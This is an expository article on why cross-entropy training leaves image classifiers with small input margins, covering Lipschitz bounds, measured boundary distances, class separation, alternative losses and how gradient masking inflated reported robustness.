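# Why ordinary cross-entropy training leaves classifiers with small margins, and what robust training changes

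## What are a decision boundary, a margin and an adversarial example?

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most current image classifiers are neural networks, which engineers usually train by adjusting their weights until the cross-entropy loss is small on a set of labelled examples. The resulting networks label most new photographs correctly, but someone with access to the network can usually find a change to a photograph, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the answer wrong. Geometrically, the surface where the network switches from one class to another passes very close to the photographs. To explain why ordinary training leaves that surface so close, and what moves it, we need to distinguish three quantities that are all called the margin.

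### Logits, loss and boundary

For an input x, a network with K classes computes K raw scores, f_1(x) to f_K(x), called logits. Its answer is the class with the largest logit. To get probabilities, one exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials, an operation called softmax. The cross-entropy loss on an example whose correct class is y is minus the logarithm of the probability that y receives. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, write it in a form that makes its behaviour easy to see:

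loss = log(1 + Σ exp(f_k(x) − f_y(x))), where the sum runs over all classes k other than y.

The cross-entropy loss depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to every logit doesn't change it. The loss keeps falling as the correct logit increases relative to the others, but it never reaches zero. With two classes, the only difference is s(x) = f_1(x) − f_2(x). If the label y is +1 for the first class and −1 for the second, the loss becomes log(1 + exp(−y·s(x))), the logistic loss.

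The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two classes tie. For two classes and a linear score s(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant, the boundary is flat (a line in two dimensions, a hyperplane in more), but a network's boundary can bend. Clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test inputs that the classifier gets right, depends only on which side of the boundary each input lies. Two classifiers with the same clean accuracy can therefore have boundaries at very different distances from the inputs.

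### Small changes and what they can do

A norm measures how far a changed input is from the original. Let δ be the list of changes to the input's coordinates, such as the pixels of an image. The ℓ2 norm of δ is its Euclidean length, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the changes. For example, take an image of 28 by 28 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. Changing each of its 784 pixels by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.28. Changing a single pixel by 0.28 gives the same ℓ2 norm but an ℓ∞ norm of 0.28. Neither the ℓ2 nor the ℓ∞ norm matches human perception well (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*), but each makes it possible to state exactly how much change is allowed. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change, measured in a stated norm, that an adversary may make.

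An adversarial example is an input x + δ, with δ within the budget, that the classifier gets wrong even though it gets x right. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and found a visually hard-to-distinguish adversarial example for every image they tried. The direction of the change matters much more than its size. On handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel made the images hardly readable, but the classifier still labeled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced its accuracy to zero.

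Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right under every change within the budget ε. It equals clean accuracy at ε = 0 and never rises as ε grows. Nobody can test every point in a ball around an image, and Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that exact verification is NP-complete for common networks, which makes it impractical for networks of useful size. Researchers therefore compute upper and lower bounds instead. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because an attack can miss changes that would fool the classifier. Certificates, which are proofs that no change below some size alters the classifier's answer, give a lower bound.

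### Output margin and input margin

The output margin of an example is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. It is positive exactly when the classifier is right, and it is measured in the same units as the logits. The input margin is the distance from x to the nearest point of the decision boundary, in a stated norm. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines both and calls the first the class or logit margin; older texts call the two the functional and geometric margins. Robustness depends on the input margin, because a correctly classified input stays correctly classified under every change of size at most ε if its input margin exceeds ε, whatever its output margin.

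For a linear classifier one can compute the input margin exactly. A change δ reaches the boundary when w·(x + δ) + b = 0, that is, when w·δ = −(w·x + b). Hölder's inequality limits how much a change of given size can do: |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖_q times ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The norm with index q is the dual of the norm with index p. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1. Every change that reaches the boundary therefore has size at least |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q, and some change attains this value. In ℓ2 it runs straight along w. In ℓ∞ it moves every coordinate by the same amount, each in the direction that the sign of its weight dictates. Hence

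input margin = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q.

With several classes, Hein and Andriushchenko apply the same formula to the predicted class and each other class j, using the difference between their weight vectors, and take the smallest result.

For example, let w = (3, 4) and b = −5, and let x = (1, 1) belong to the positive class. The score is 3 + 4 − 5 = 2. The ℓ2 norm of w is 5, so the ℓ2 distance from x to the boundary is 2/5 = 0.4, and the nearest point on the boundary is (0.76, 0.68). The ℓ1 norm of w is 7, so the ℓ∞ distance is 2/7. Multiplying w and b by ten gives the values in the right-hand column.

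| At x = (1, 1) | w = (3, 4), b = −5 | w = (30, 40), b = −50 |
|---|---|---|
| Output margin | 2 | 20 |
| Probability of the correct class | 0.881 | 0.999999998 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.127 | 0.000000002 |
| ℓ2 input margin | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| ℓ∞ input margin | 0.286 | 0.286 |

The second classifier's predictions are far more confident and its loss is almost zero, but its decision boundary is the same line in the plane, so an adversary needs exactly the same change to an input to get it misclassified.

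### The normalised margin

Scaling up the weights can inflate output margins, so theorists use the normalised margin, which is the smallest output margin over the training set divided by the appropriate power of the norm of the weights. For a linear classifier with b = 0, the power is one, and dividing by the ℓ2 norm of w gives the smallest input margin, which is the ℓ2 distance from the boundary to the closest training point.

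In a deep network, the normalised margin and the input margin are different quantities. If the network has L layers of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and no added constants, doubling every weight multiplies every logit by 2^L. The difference between logits is therefore normalised by dividing it by the L-th power of the norm of all the weights. The result doesn't depend on the scale of the weights, but it is a ratio of logits to weights and doesn't measure distance between inputs. A theorem showing that training increases the normalised margin therefore doesn't settle whether training also increases the input margin.

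### How many tiny changes add up

The dual norm explains why high-dimensional inputs are so vulnerable to small perturbations. Under an ℓ∞ budget, which lets an adversary change each coordinate by at most ε, the adversary can shift a linear score by up to ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that with n coordinates and weights of average absolute value m, this shift is εmn, so it grows in proportion to n even though no coordinate changes by more than ε.

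A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and digital images usually store brightness in steps of 1/255 of the full range. If a linear classifier's weights all have size 0.01, moving every number one step in whichever direction hurts the correct class shifts the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. That is enough to bring an input with a probability of 99.7% for the correct class down to a tie. If the directions are random instead, the contributions mostly cancel, and the shift has a standard deviation of about 0.015.

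Goodfellow and colleagues tested the chosen change on a linear classifier (logistic regression) that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% when each pixel could move by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of that size is visible, but they argue that people can still read the digits easily because each pixel essentially records ink or no ink.

Dimension alone does not determine the margin, because the clean score is also a sum over n coordinates and may grow with n too. When b = 0, the ℓ∞ input margin |w·x| / ‖w‖₁ is a weighted average of how strongly each coordinate favours the predicted class. It is large if the typical coordinate provides strong evidence for that class, and small if the classifier reaches a confident prediction by adding up weak evidence from many coordinates, which high dimension makes possible.

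It is less clear whether the argument applies to neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that networks behave linearly enough around an input to be fooled in the same way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption on networks made of linear pieces. It found that an image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and that the direction of attack crossed more pieces than a random direction did. The calculation is therefore exact only for linear classifiers. But the slope may not change much from one piece to the next, and attacks built on the linear approximation do work. With the same budget of 0.25, one such attack made a nonlinear digit classifier mislabel 89.4% of the altered test images.

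### A bound that also holds for networks

For a network one needs a statement that allows the slope to vary. Let g_j(x) = f_y(x) − f_j(x) be the lead of the correct class over class j. Suppose this lead has Lipschitz constant L_j: between any two inputs it changes by at most L_j times the distance between them. For a differentiable function on the whole input space, this constant is the largest dual norm that the gradient takes anywhere. An adversary who wants class j to draw level must bring g_j down to zero, and the lead cannot fall faster than L_j per unit of distance. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, picture this as a double cone. The graph of g_j stays between two straight lines of slope plus and minus L_j through its value at x, and the lower line meets zero at distance g_j(x) / L_j. Taking the worst rival gives

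input margin ≥ the smallest value, over all j ≠ y, of (f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / L_j.

More simply, the input margin is at least the output margin divided by the largest L_j. For a linear classifier the bound is exact, because L_j is the dual norm of the difference between the weight vectors. If we know only the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L of the full logit vector, the divisor becomes √2·L, because one logit can fall while another rises.

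The bound may be very loose. Szegedy and colleagues bounded each layer of AlexNet, an early image network, separately, and the bounds for its eight weight layers multiply to about 790,000. With that constant, an output margin of 10 guarantees that the prediction stays the same only up to an ℓ2 distance of about 0.000009. They noted that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist. More than a decade later, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, describe such numerical bounds on standard networks as vacuous. One reason is that a global constant depends on the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. Hein and Andriushchenko observe that an ideal robust classifier would be nearly flat around the data and steep only in between. They therefore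 measure the slope only within a ball around x, which gives a guarantee no larger than the ball's radius.

Even if the ratio is loose, it shows why a large output margin is not evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one small photograph. An ordinary ResNet-56, a standard image network, has an output margin of 10.2, but a change to the image with an ℓ2 size of about 0.07 is enough to reduce it to zero. The other network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 by construction, and its prediction is certified not to change within a distance of about 0.24. By the formula above, its output margin is roughly 0.34. This is about a thirtieth of the ResNet's margin, yet the decision boundary is more than three times as far away.

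Cross-entropy training acts directly on the numerator of this ratio, because the loss on an example falls whenever the correct logit rises relative to the others. Scaling up the last layer's weights therefore lowers the loss on every example the network already classifies correctly, but it increases the denominator by the same factor and leaves the boundary where it was. The denominator does not appear in the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that standard supervised training does not specify that the learned function should resist adversarial changes.

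## How close do trained boundaries lie to the data, and is there room to move them?

An ordinarily trained image classifier has a tiny input margin. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the margins of two ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. One network was trained ordinarily and the other adversarially. In adversarial training, an attack searches for the most harmful change to each training image, here with an ℓ2 size of at most 0.5, and the network learns from the changed images. They used 100 test images, ten per class, all of which both networks classify correctly.

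For each image x, they first searched for the smallest change δ that produces a wrong answer. Their program minimises 1/L + κ‖δ‖, where L is the cross-entropy loss on the changed image and κ is a weight that the program tunes. The first term rewards a high loss and the second a small change. The result must be misclassified, and every pixel must stay within its valid range. They then repeated the search with one more condition, that the new change be at right angles to all the earlier ones, and stopped after 50 directions per image. The first direction gives an estimate of the input margin, and the later ones show in how many independent directions the boundary is close. For the first direction they report these accuracies:

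| ℓ2 size of the change | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 86.29% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 79.93% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 65.4% |
| 1 | 0% | 36.33% |

The percentages match each network's clean accuracy multiplied by the share of the 100 images that survive, so 1.91% corresponds to two images and 79.93% to 88. The ordinary network is 4.4 percentage points more accurate on clean images but far less accurate at every nonzero perturbation size.

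A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. If a change of ℓ2 size 0.25 is spread evenly over them, each number moves by 0.25/√3072, or about 0.0045 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is just over one brightness step of 1/255. A change of size 0.1, spread the same way, moves each number by less than half a step. A change of that size was enough to fool the ordinary network on 46 of the 100 images.

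### Many directions, and a bent surface

The boundary is close in many directions at once. In the tenth direction, a change of size 0.25 fooled the ordinary network on 89 of the 100 images, and a change of 0.5 fooled it on all of them. A change of 0.25 in that direction never fooled the adversarially trained network. Paiton and colleagues also tried random mixtures of the directions they had found, and the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they mixed in more directions. They take this as evidence against the early idea that adversarial examples are isolated points. The result is limited because fifty directions are a small part of a space with 3,072, and margins differ greatly by direction. The averages over random mixtures also leave out every case in which the boundary lay beyond the valid pixel range, which probably makes the typical distance look shorter than it is.

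Dozens of close crossings in directions at right angles to one another mean that the boundary bends, or that boundaries with several classes surround the image, though an inexact search could account for some of the crossings. A single flat boundary could not produce this pattern, because the shortest path to it is perpendicular, and any direction at right angles to that path runs parallel to the boundary and never meets it.

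The researchers also measured the boundary's curvature, using 50 images and ten directions per image. The principal curvatures at a point on a surface are all zero if the surface is flat and all 1/r if it is a sphere of radius r. They checked their formula on spheres, where formulas from earlier work gave wrong values. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, both next to adversarial examples and between pairs of test images. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey, had already reported flatter boundaries after adversarial training. It also reported that adding a direct penalty on curvature to standard training gives comparable robustness, which suggests that flatness is more than a side effect of learning from attacks.

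Architecture affected boundary distances much less than the training method did. With ordinary training, a much larger network (WideResNet-70-16) had almost the same distances as the ResNet-50. With adversarial training, the larger network's boundary was somewhat farther away, but this difference was small compared with the difference between the training methods. Both are residual networks, so the comparison doesn't cover very different designs. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the distances were much larger, but adversarial training again gave larger distances than ordinary training. When images were perturbed by an ℓ2 distance of 2 in the direction where the boundary was nearest, accuracy was 1.77% after ordinary training and 68.99% after adversarial training.

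The test used only 100 images and pretrained CIFAR-10 models from 2019 and 2020, with one training run per model. Sampling error on a share of 72 in 100 is about nine points either way, which is small compared with the gap between 72 and 0. The search for the boundary adds more uncertainty than this, because an attack gives only an upper bound on the distance. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that different attacks of this kind return different distances for the same image, and that the gap to the true minimum is unknown. This hardly matters for the ordinary network, because a better attack could only show that the boundary is even closer. But the distances for the adversarially trained network may be too large.

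### The boundary approaches during training

You can't tell from a finished network whether the boundary started out close to the data or moved there during training. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) tracks the distance between the data and the boundary through training, using an attack called DeepFool. DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the predicted class changes. The paper's main example is a convolutional network trained with cross-entropy on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing.

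Before training, the boundary was very close to the images. The average distance jumped during the first pass through the data, then declined over the rest of the 40 passes. Overfitting is a poor explanation, because the distance shrank while the error on test images was still falling, and the distance was about the same for training and test images. Part of the decline may come from images the network used to get wrong, which join the correctly classified ones with margins near zero when the boundary moves past them. But Mickisch and colleagues also saw a general drift towards smaller margins that these images cannot fully explain.

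When they replaced half of each training batch with attacked images, the same architecture kept its boundary much farther from the data. On MNIST, the average ℓ2 distance rose slightly during adversarial training and ended nearly twice as large as with ordinary training. A lack of capacity therefore cannot explain the small margins, at least on these simple tasks. They report that the boundary also moves toward the data during ordinary training on CIFAR-10, but left the graphs for a later version of the paper.

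A more accurate network does not necessarily have a more convoluted boundary. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) estimated the size of the boundary by measuring the volume of a thin layer around it. Among convolutional networks trained with different amounts of dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the more accurate ones had smaller boundaries. The relation was less stable for fully connected networks.

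### How far apart the classes are

The distance between classes limits how far a boundary can lie from the data. If two images of different classes lie within twice the budget of each other, some third image is within the budget of both, and any label the classifier gives it is wrong for at least one of them. To measure whether this happens in standard datasets, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, computed the exact ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains ImageNet photographs from a selection grouped into nine classes. The last column gives half the smallest distance between training images of different classes, divided by the budget. Robustness on the training set is possible as long as this ratio exceeds 1.

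| Dataset | Usual ℓ∞ budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Half the training distance ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

They left out a handful of images, mostly duplicates with contradictory labels. Everywhere else there is room to spare, though not much on SVHN.

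Yang and colleagues use this separation to build a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Suppose that any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, let f_i(x) be the distance from x to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and let the classifier choose the class with the smallest f_i. For an input of class y, f_y is 0 and every other f_j is at least 2. By the triangle inequality, moving the input by less than r changes each of these values by less than 1, so f_y stays below 1, every other f_j stays above 1, and the answer stays correct. Each f_i has a Lipschitz constant of 1/r, so the classifier meets the condition from the Lipschitz bound, with a sufficient lead for the correct class and a gentle slope. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106.

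Even when classes come close, one can still compute the lowest error that any classifier could reach on a dataset under attack. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) does this by treating each example as a node, linking examples of different classes whose surrounding balls overlap, and solving a linear program on the resulting structure. Adversarially trained networks have an error well above this minimum, and the gap is much larger with many classes than with two.

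### Why a possible classifier may be out of reach

The construction of Yang and colleagues uses the distance to every possible member of a class, but they note that their measurements cover particular images, not the whole distribution. One of their control experiments shows that separation on a finite sample proves little. When they gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the smallest distance between differently labelled training images fell from 0.212 to 0.125, still more than twice the budget of 0.031. The average distance to the nearest image with another label fell only from 0.479 to 0.476. A robust classifier therefore exists for the randomly labelled training set too, although its labels have no pattern to learn. Much of the measured separation reflects how sparsely 50,000 images fill a space of 3,072 dimensions.

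Standard networks can represent such classifiers. When Yang and colleagues also trained a network on the test images, it reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. When the network saw only the training images, adversarial training gave 83.5% clean accuracy and 43.5% accuracy under attack on the test images. Its accuracy under attack on the training images was about 93.5%. Ordinary training gave 93.8% clean test accuracy and 0% under attack. Adversarial training had moved the boundary away from the training images, but much of that gain did not carry over to new images. Adding dropout raised robust test accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9% on SVHN but did not help on CIFAR-10 (43.5% without dropout, 43.1% with it).

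Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove that such a gap can be unavoidable with the available data. In their example, every coordinate of an input except the last is +1 or −1 at random, and the label is some arbitrary function of these coordinates. The last coordinate is a tiny number whose sign equals the label. A classifier that uses only this sign is always right, but an adversary can set the number to zero. A robust classifier must instead learn the arbitrary function, which requires training examples covering nearly every combination of the other coordinates.

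Their construction uses 23 dimensions for 50,000 training examples. The 22 large coordinates can take about 4.2 million combinations of values, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. A learner can only guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy, averaged over the possible functions, is below 51%. Yet inputs of different classes always differ by 2 in at least one large coordinate, so the classes are well separated and a perfectly robust classifier exists.

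The example is artificial, but related difficulties arise even when a straight line or plane can separate the classes. Many such planes may be perfectly accurate, but only one is as robust as possible. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows that finding it requires examples near the edges of both classes, and that the number needed grows with the dimension. The network can also be too small. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that for some linearly separable, well-separated data, a ReLU network needs a size exponential in the dimension to reach high robust accuracy. These are worst cases, and the network trained on the CIFAR-10 test images was large enough to fit that finite set.

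Evidence from real images suggests that the amount of data matters a lot. Prach and Lampert trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 on CIFAR-10, so their results rest on certificates rather than attacks. One such network was almost perfect on the training images, with a guarantee against every change of ℓ2 size up to 1, but it did much worse on test images at every size. They also built a single design that reached 93.2% clean accuracy with one loss function and 61.7% certified robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.14 with another, so the architecture was not the cause. Doubling the training set while keeping total computation constant raised certified robust accuracy by about 5 percentage points. At that rate, a gain of 30 points would take 64 times as many images, and probably more, because the gains shrink as accuracy approaches 100%.

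## What does cross-entropy reward, and would another loss on clean data do better?

More data makes a robust classifier easier to find, but the cross-entropy loss is the same for a robust classifier and a fragile one if both give the same logits on the training images. The loss is an average over those images, and each term depends only on the logits at one of them.

### Two boundaries with the same loss

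Suppose inputs have a single coordinate and there are two training points, one at −1 with label −1 and one at +1 with label +1. One classifier computes the score s(x) = 5x, so its boundary is at 0. A second classifier's score rises from −5 at x = −1 to 0 at x = 0.9, with a slope of about 2.6, and then to 5 at x = 1, with a slope of 50. A small ReLU network can compute this second score exactly.

| | Boundary at 0 | Boundary at 0.9 |
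|---|---|---|
| Output margin at each point | 5 | 5 |
| Cross-entropy loss at each point | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| Input margin of the point at −1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Input margin of the point at +1 | 1 | 0.1 |

An adversary with a budget of 0.2 can make the classifier mislabel the point at +1 in the second case but not in the first, even though the training loss is the same in both.

A linear classifier doesn't have this freedom. A straight line through the scores −5 and 5 has to cross zero in the middle. If we keep the slope at 5 and move the boundary to 0.9, the output margins become 9.5 and 0.5, and the average loss rises from 0.0067 to 0.24. So at a fixed slope, cross-entropy is lowest when the boundary is in the middle. The problem arises with flexible classifiers, which can be steep in one place and gentle in another. Many of them reach the same low loss, and which one training finds depends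 on the algorithm and the network.

### Larger logits and fading gradients

Larger logits can lower the loss without moving the boundary, as multiplying the linear classifier's weights by ten showed. Doubling an output margin from 2 to 4, for example, cuts the loss from 0.127 to 0.018. When the data are separable, meaning that some classifier of the kind considered gets every example right, scaling up that classifier's logits always lowers the loss further, so no finite set of weights minimises it.

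The reward for a larger margin also shrinks quickly as the margin grows. With two classes, the slope of the loss with respect to the output margin m has size 1/(1 + e^m), which is close to e^(−m) once m is more than a few units. This slope scales the example's contribution to the weight gradient. It is 0.88 for an example misclassified by a margin of 2, 0.0067 for a correct one with margin 5, and 0.000045 for a correct one with margin 10, so the first slope is about 19,000 times the last.

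The gradient that cross-entropy sends to an example's logits depends on the output margin, not on the distance to the boundary. In the second classifier above, the point at +1 is nineteen times closer to the boundary than the point at −1, but the gradient on its logits is the same, and tiny. As output margins grow during training, images very close to the boundary have almost no influence on its position, provided the score climbs steeply enough between the boundary and the image.

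*Well-classified Examples are Underestimated in Classification with Deep Neural Networks* (2021) treats the fading as a flaw. It proposes an "encouraging loss" that gives well-classified examples more weight than cross-entropy does, and argues that this enlarges the classification margin and helps under adversarial attack. The extra weight may well change which classifier training finds, but the network can still lower the loss by raising the logits at the training point while leaving the boundary 0.1 away.

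### What unlimited data would settle

Suppose the training set were infinite, and let η(x) be the probability that an input x has label +1. The expected loss at x for a score s is then η·log(1 + e^(−s)) + (1 − η)·log(1 + e^s). Setting its derivative with respect to s to zero gives s = log(η/(1 − η)), which converts back to the probability η. The ideal cross-entropy classifier therefore outputs the true label probability wherever data occur.

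*Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) also gives the ideal scores for two other losses. The ideal score is 2η − 1 for the square loss, (s − y)², and the sign of 2η − 1 for the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·s). All three ideal scores change sign at η = 1/2, so if data occur everywhere, all three losses put the boundary in the same place.

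If the label is always certain and the classes are separated, no data occur in the gap between them. The expected loss does not constrain the score there, and as Hu and colleagues note, the boundary is no longer unique. Even with infinitely many examples spread to the left of −1 and to the right of +1, the boundary at 0.9 would be as good as the one at 0. To the extent that adversarial examples lie in such gaps, no amount of ordinary data determines their labels.

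In their proofs, Hu and colleagues add Gaussian noise to every input, which gives both classes some probability everywhere and makes the boundary unique. With the two points at −1 and +1, equally common, the boundary then falls at 0 by symmetry, whether the loss is cross-entropy or the square loss. Without the noise, the boundary is undetermined because there are no inputs in the gap between the points, not because cross-entropy uses a logarithm.

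### Losses that stop rewarding larger logits

Several other losses stop the logits from growing without limit. Kobayashi (2019), in *Large Margin In Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss*, writes the hinge loss and cross-entropy in the same form, L(ρ − m), where m is the output margin, L is an increasing function and ρ is a required lead. The hinge loss has ρ = 1 and is zero once the margin reaches 1. Cross-entropy has a smooth L and a lead that varies with the logits of the wrong classes. The lead is near zero when one of these logits is much larger than the rest, and log(K − 1) when they are all equal, which is about 2.2 for ten classes. Cross-entropy therefore already includes a kind of margin, measured in logits.

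The hinge loss is known for large margins because of the support vector machine, a linear classifier that minimises the hinge loss together with the norm of its weights. If every training point has an output margin of at least 1, its distance from a linear boundary is at least 1/‖w‖. A small norm therefore means a large distance, and the penalty keeps the norm small. Without the penalty, the hinge loss is zero for both classifiers in the example. The hinge loss is also awkward to use in deep networks. Kobayashi's networks did not train properly with it, which he attributes to the loss updating only two logits per example.

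The square loss penalises a score above the target as well as one below it, so scaling the logits up past their targets doesn't reduce the loss. But if we divide the scores of both example classifiers by five, they hit their targets of −1 and +1 exactly, so the two classifiers again have the same loss.

Label smoothing keeps cross-entropy but changes the targets. With K classes and a smoothing factor α, the correct class gets a target probability of 1 − α + α/K and every other class α/K. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, rewrite the result in terms of the leads M_i of the correct logit over each wrong one:

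loss = log(1 + Σ exp(−M_i)) + (α/K)·Σ M_i.

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy and falls as the leads grow, while the second rises. If all the leads are equal, the sum of the two terms is lowest when each lead is M = log(K/α − K + 1). With ten classes, M is 4.5 at α = 0.1 and 0.75 at α = 0.9. Fu and colleagues found that logits ranged roughly from −5 to 15 without smoothing and from −0.08 to 0.7 at α = 0.9.

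These changes seemed to make networks far more robust. Goibert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, reported that smoothing generally helped against four kinds of attack on three image datasets, with no extra computation in training. Fu and colleagues trained a large residual network on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.9 and attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image in the direction that raises the loss fastest and brings it back within the budget after every step. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, accuracy under attack was 0% for the ordinary network, about 75% for the smoothed one, and about 51% for an adversarially trained one. Smoothing lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

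Other changes to the logits that take little computation gave similar results. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty that makes the logits of pairs of clean images similar, and found the result competitive with adversarial training on two datasets. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, divided the logits by a constant, the temperature, during training only. Raising the temperature from 1 to 100 increased a ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 94.29%, less than a percentage point below its clean accuracy.

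Hu and colleagues prove a theorem about the square loss for a network with one very wide hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on two classes that lie a fixed distance apart. With high probability, the decision boundary stays at least some positive constant distance from every point where data can occur, however large the training set. The proof uses the training algorithm and the smoothness of the functions that such wide networks compute, as well as the loss. The theorem doesn't give the size of the constant, and no matching theorem shows that cross-entropy would do worse under the same conditions.

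### Margins between features

Another family of losses controls distances inside the network. The last layer computes its logits from features, which are numbers that the earlier layers extract from the image. In face recognition, engineers often scale the features and each class's weight vector to length one, so that a logit depends only on the angle between them. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) points out that this scaling stops a network from lowering the loss simply by making these vectors longer. CosFace subtracts a constant from the cosine of the angle to the correct class, and *ArcFace* (2018) adds a constant to the angle itself, so the correct class has to score higher than the others by a set amount.

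The margin is now an angle between features, which is a more geometric measure than a raw logit. But the earlier layers may still turn a tiny change in the image into a large change in that angle, and nothing in either loss prevents this.

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, make the most developed case against cross-entropy. They start from earlier work showing that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning. They argue that because the softmax loss depends only on differences between logits, it lets the features of a class spread out thinly as the loss falls. Packing those features tightly would give each image many neighbours in feature space, and so perhaps enough nearby examples to learn a robust rule.

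The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss assigns each class a fixed centre in feature space and penalises half the squared distance between an image's features and the centre of its class. The centres all have the same length and are as far apart in angle as possible, and the network picks the class with the nearest centre. With ten classes and centres of length 10, any two centres are 14.9 apart, so features exactly at their class's centre are about 7.5 from the nearest decision boundary in feature space.

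On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-32 trained this way had a clean accuracy of 92.7%, against 92.9% with cross-entropy. Under 50 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 24.8%, against 3.6%. When Pang and colleagues placed the centres at random, accuracy under the same attack was 18.4%, so most of the apparent gain came from packing the features around the centres and the rest from spacing the centres well. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under a 10-step attack was 23.4%, against 8.0% with cross-entropy.

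The paper's measurements of distance were less encouraging. The average ℓ2 change to an image needed to cause a wrong answer was 0.07 with cross-entropy, 0.17 with the new loss and 0.63 with adversarial training on cross-entropy. If an image's features start near their centre, a change of 0.17 in the image has to move them by about 7.5, more than forty times as far. The new loss separated the features well, but small changes to an image could still move them a long way.

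### How weak attacks inflated the gains

Most of these figures come from attacks that follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image, and that gradient shrinks for the same reason as the training gradient. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient as a sum in which each term is multiplied by either the probability of a wrong class or one minus the probability of the correct class. When the network is nearly certain of the correct class, all these factors are close to zero, and computer arithmetic may round them to exactly zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow even if the boundary is very close.

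Multiplying all the logits by a large constant can make the gradients vanish without changing any decision. Croce and Hein studied a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients were almost all zero, and found that dividing its logits by a constant made the PGD attack far more effective. Researchers call this gradient masking, because the adversarial examples still exist but the gradients no longer help an attack find them.

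An attack that maximises cross-entropy can also fail even with perfect gradients. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares two outputs an attack might reach. In a version of its example adapted to ten classes, the first output gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the others 0.10 each. The second gives the correct class 0.49 and one rival 0.51. Only the second is a wrong answer, but its cross-entropy loss is 0.71 and that of the first is 2.21, so maximising the loss favours the first.

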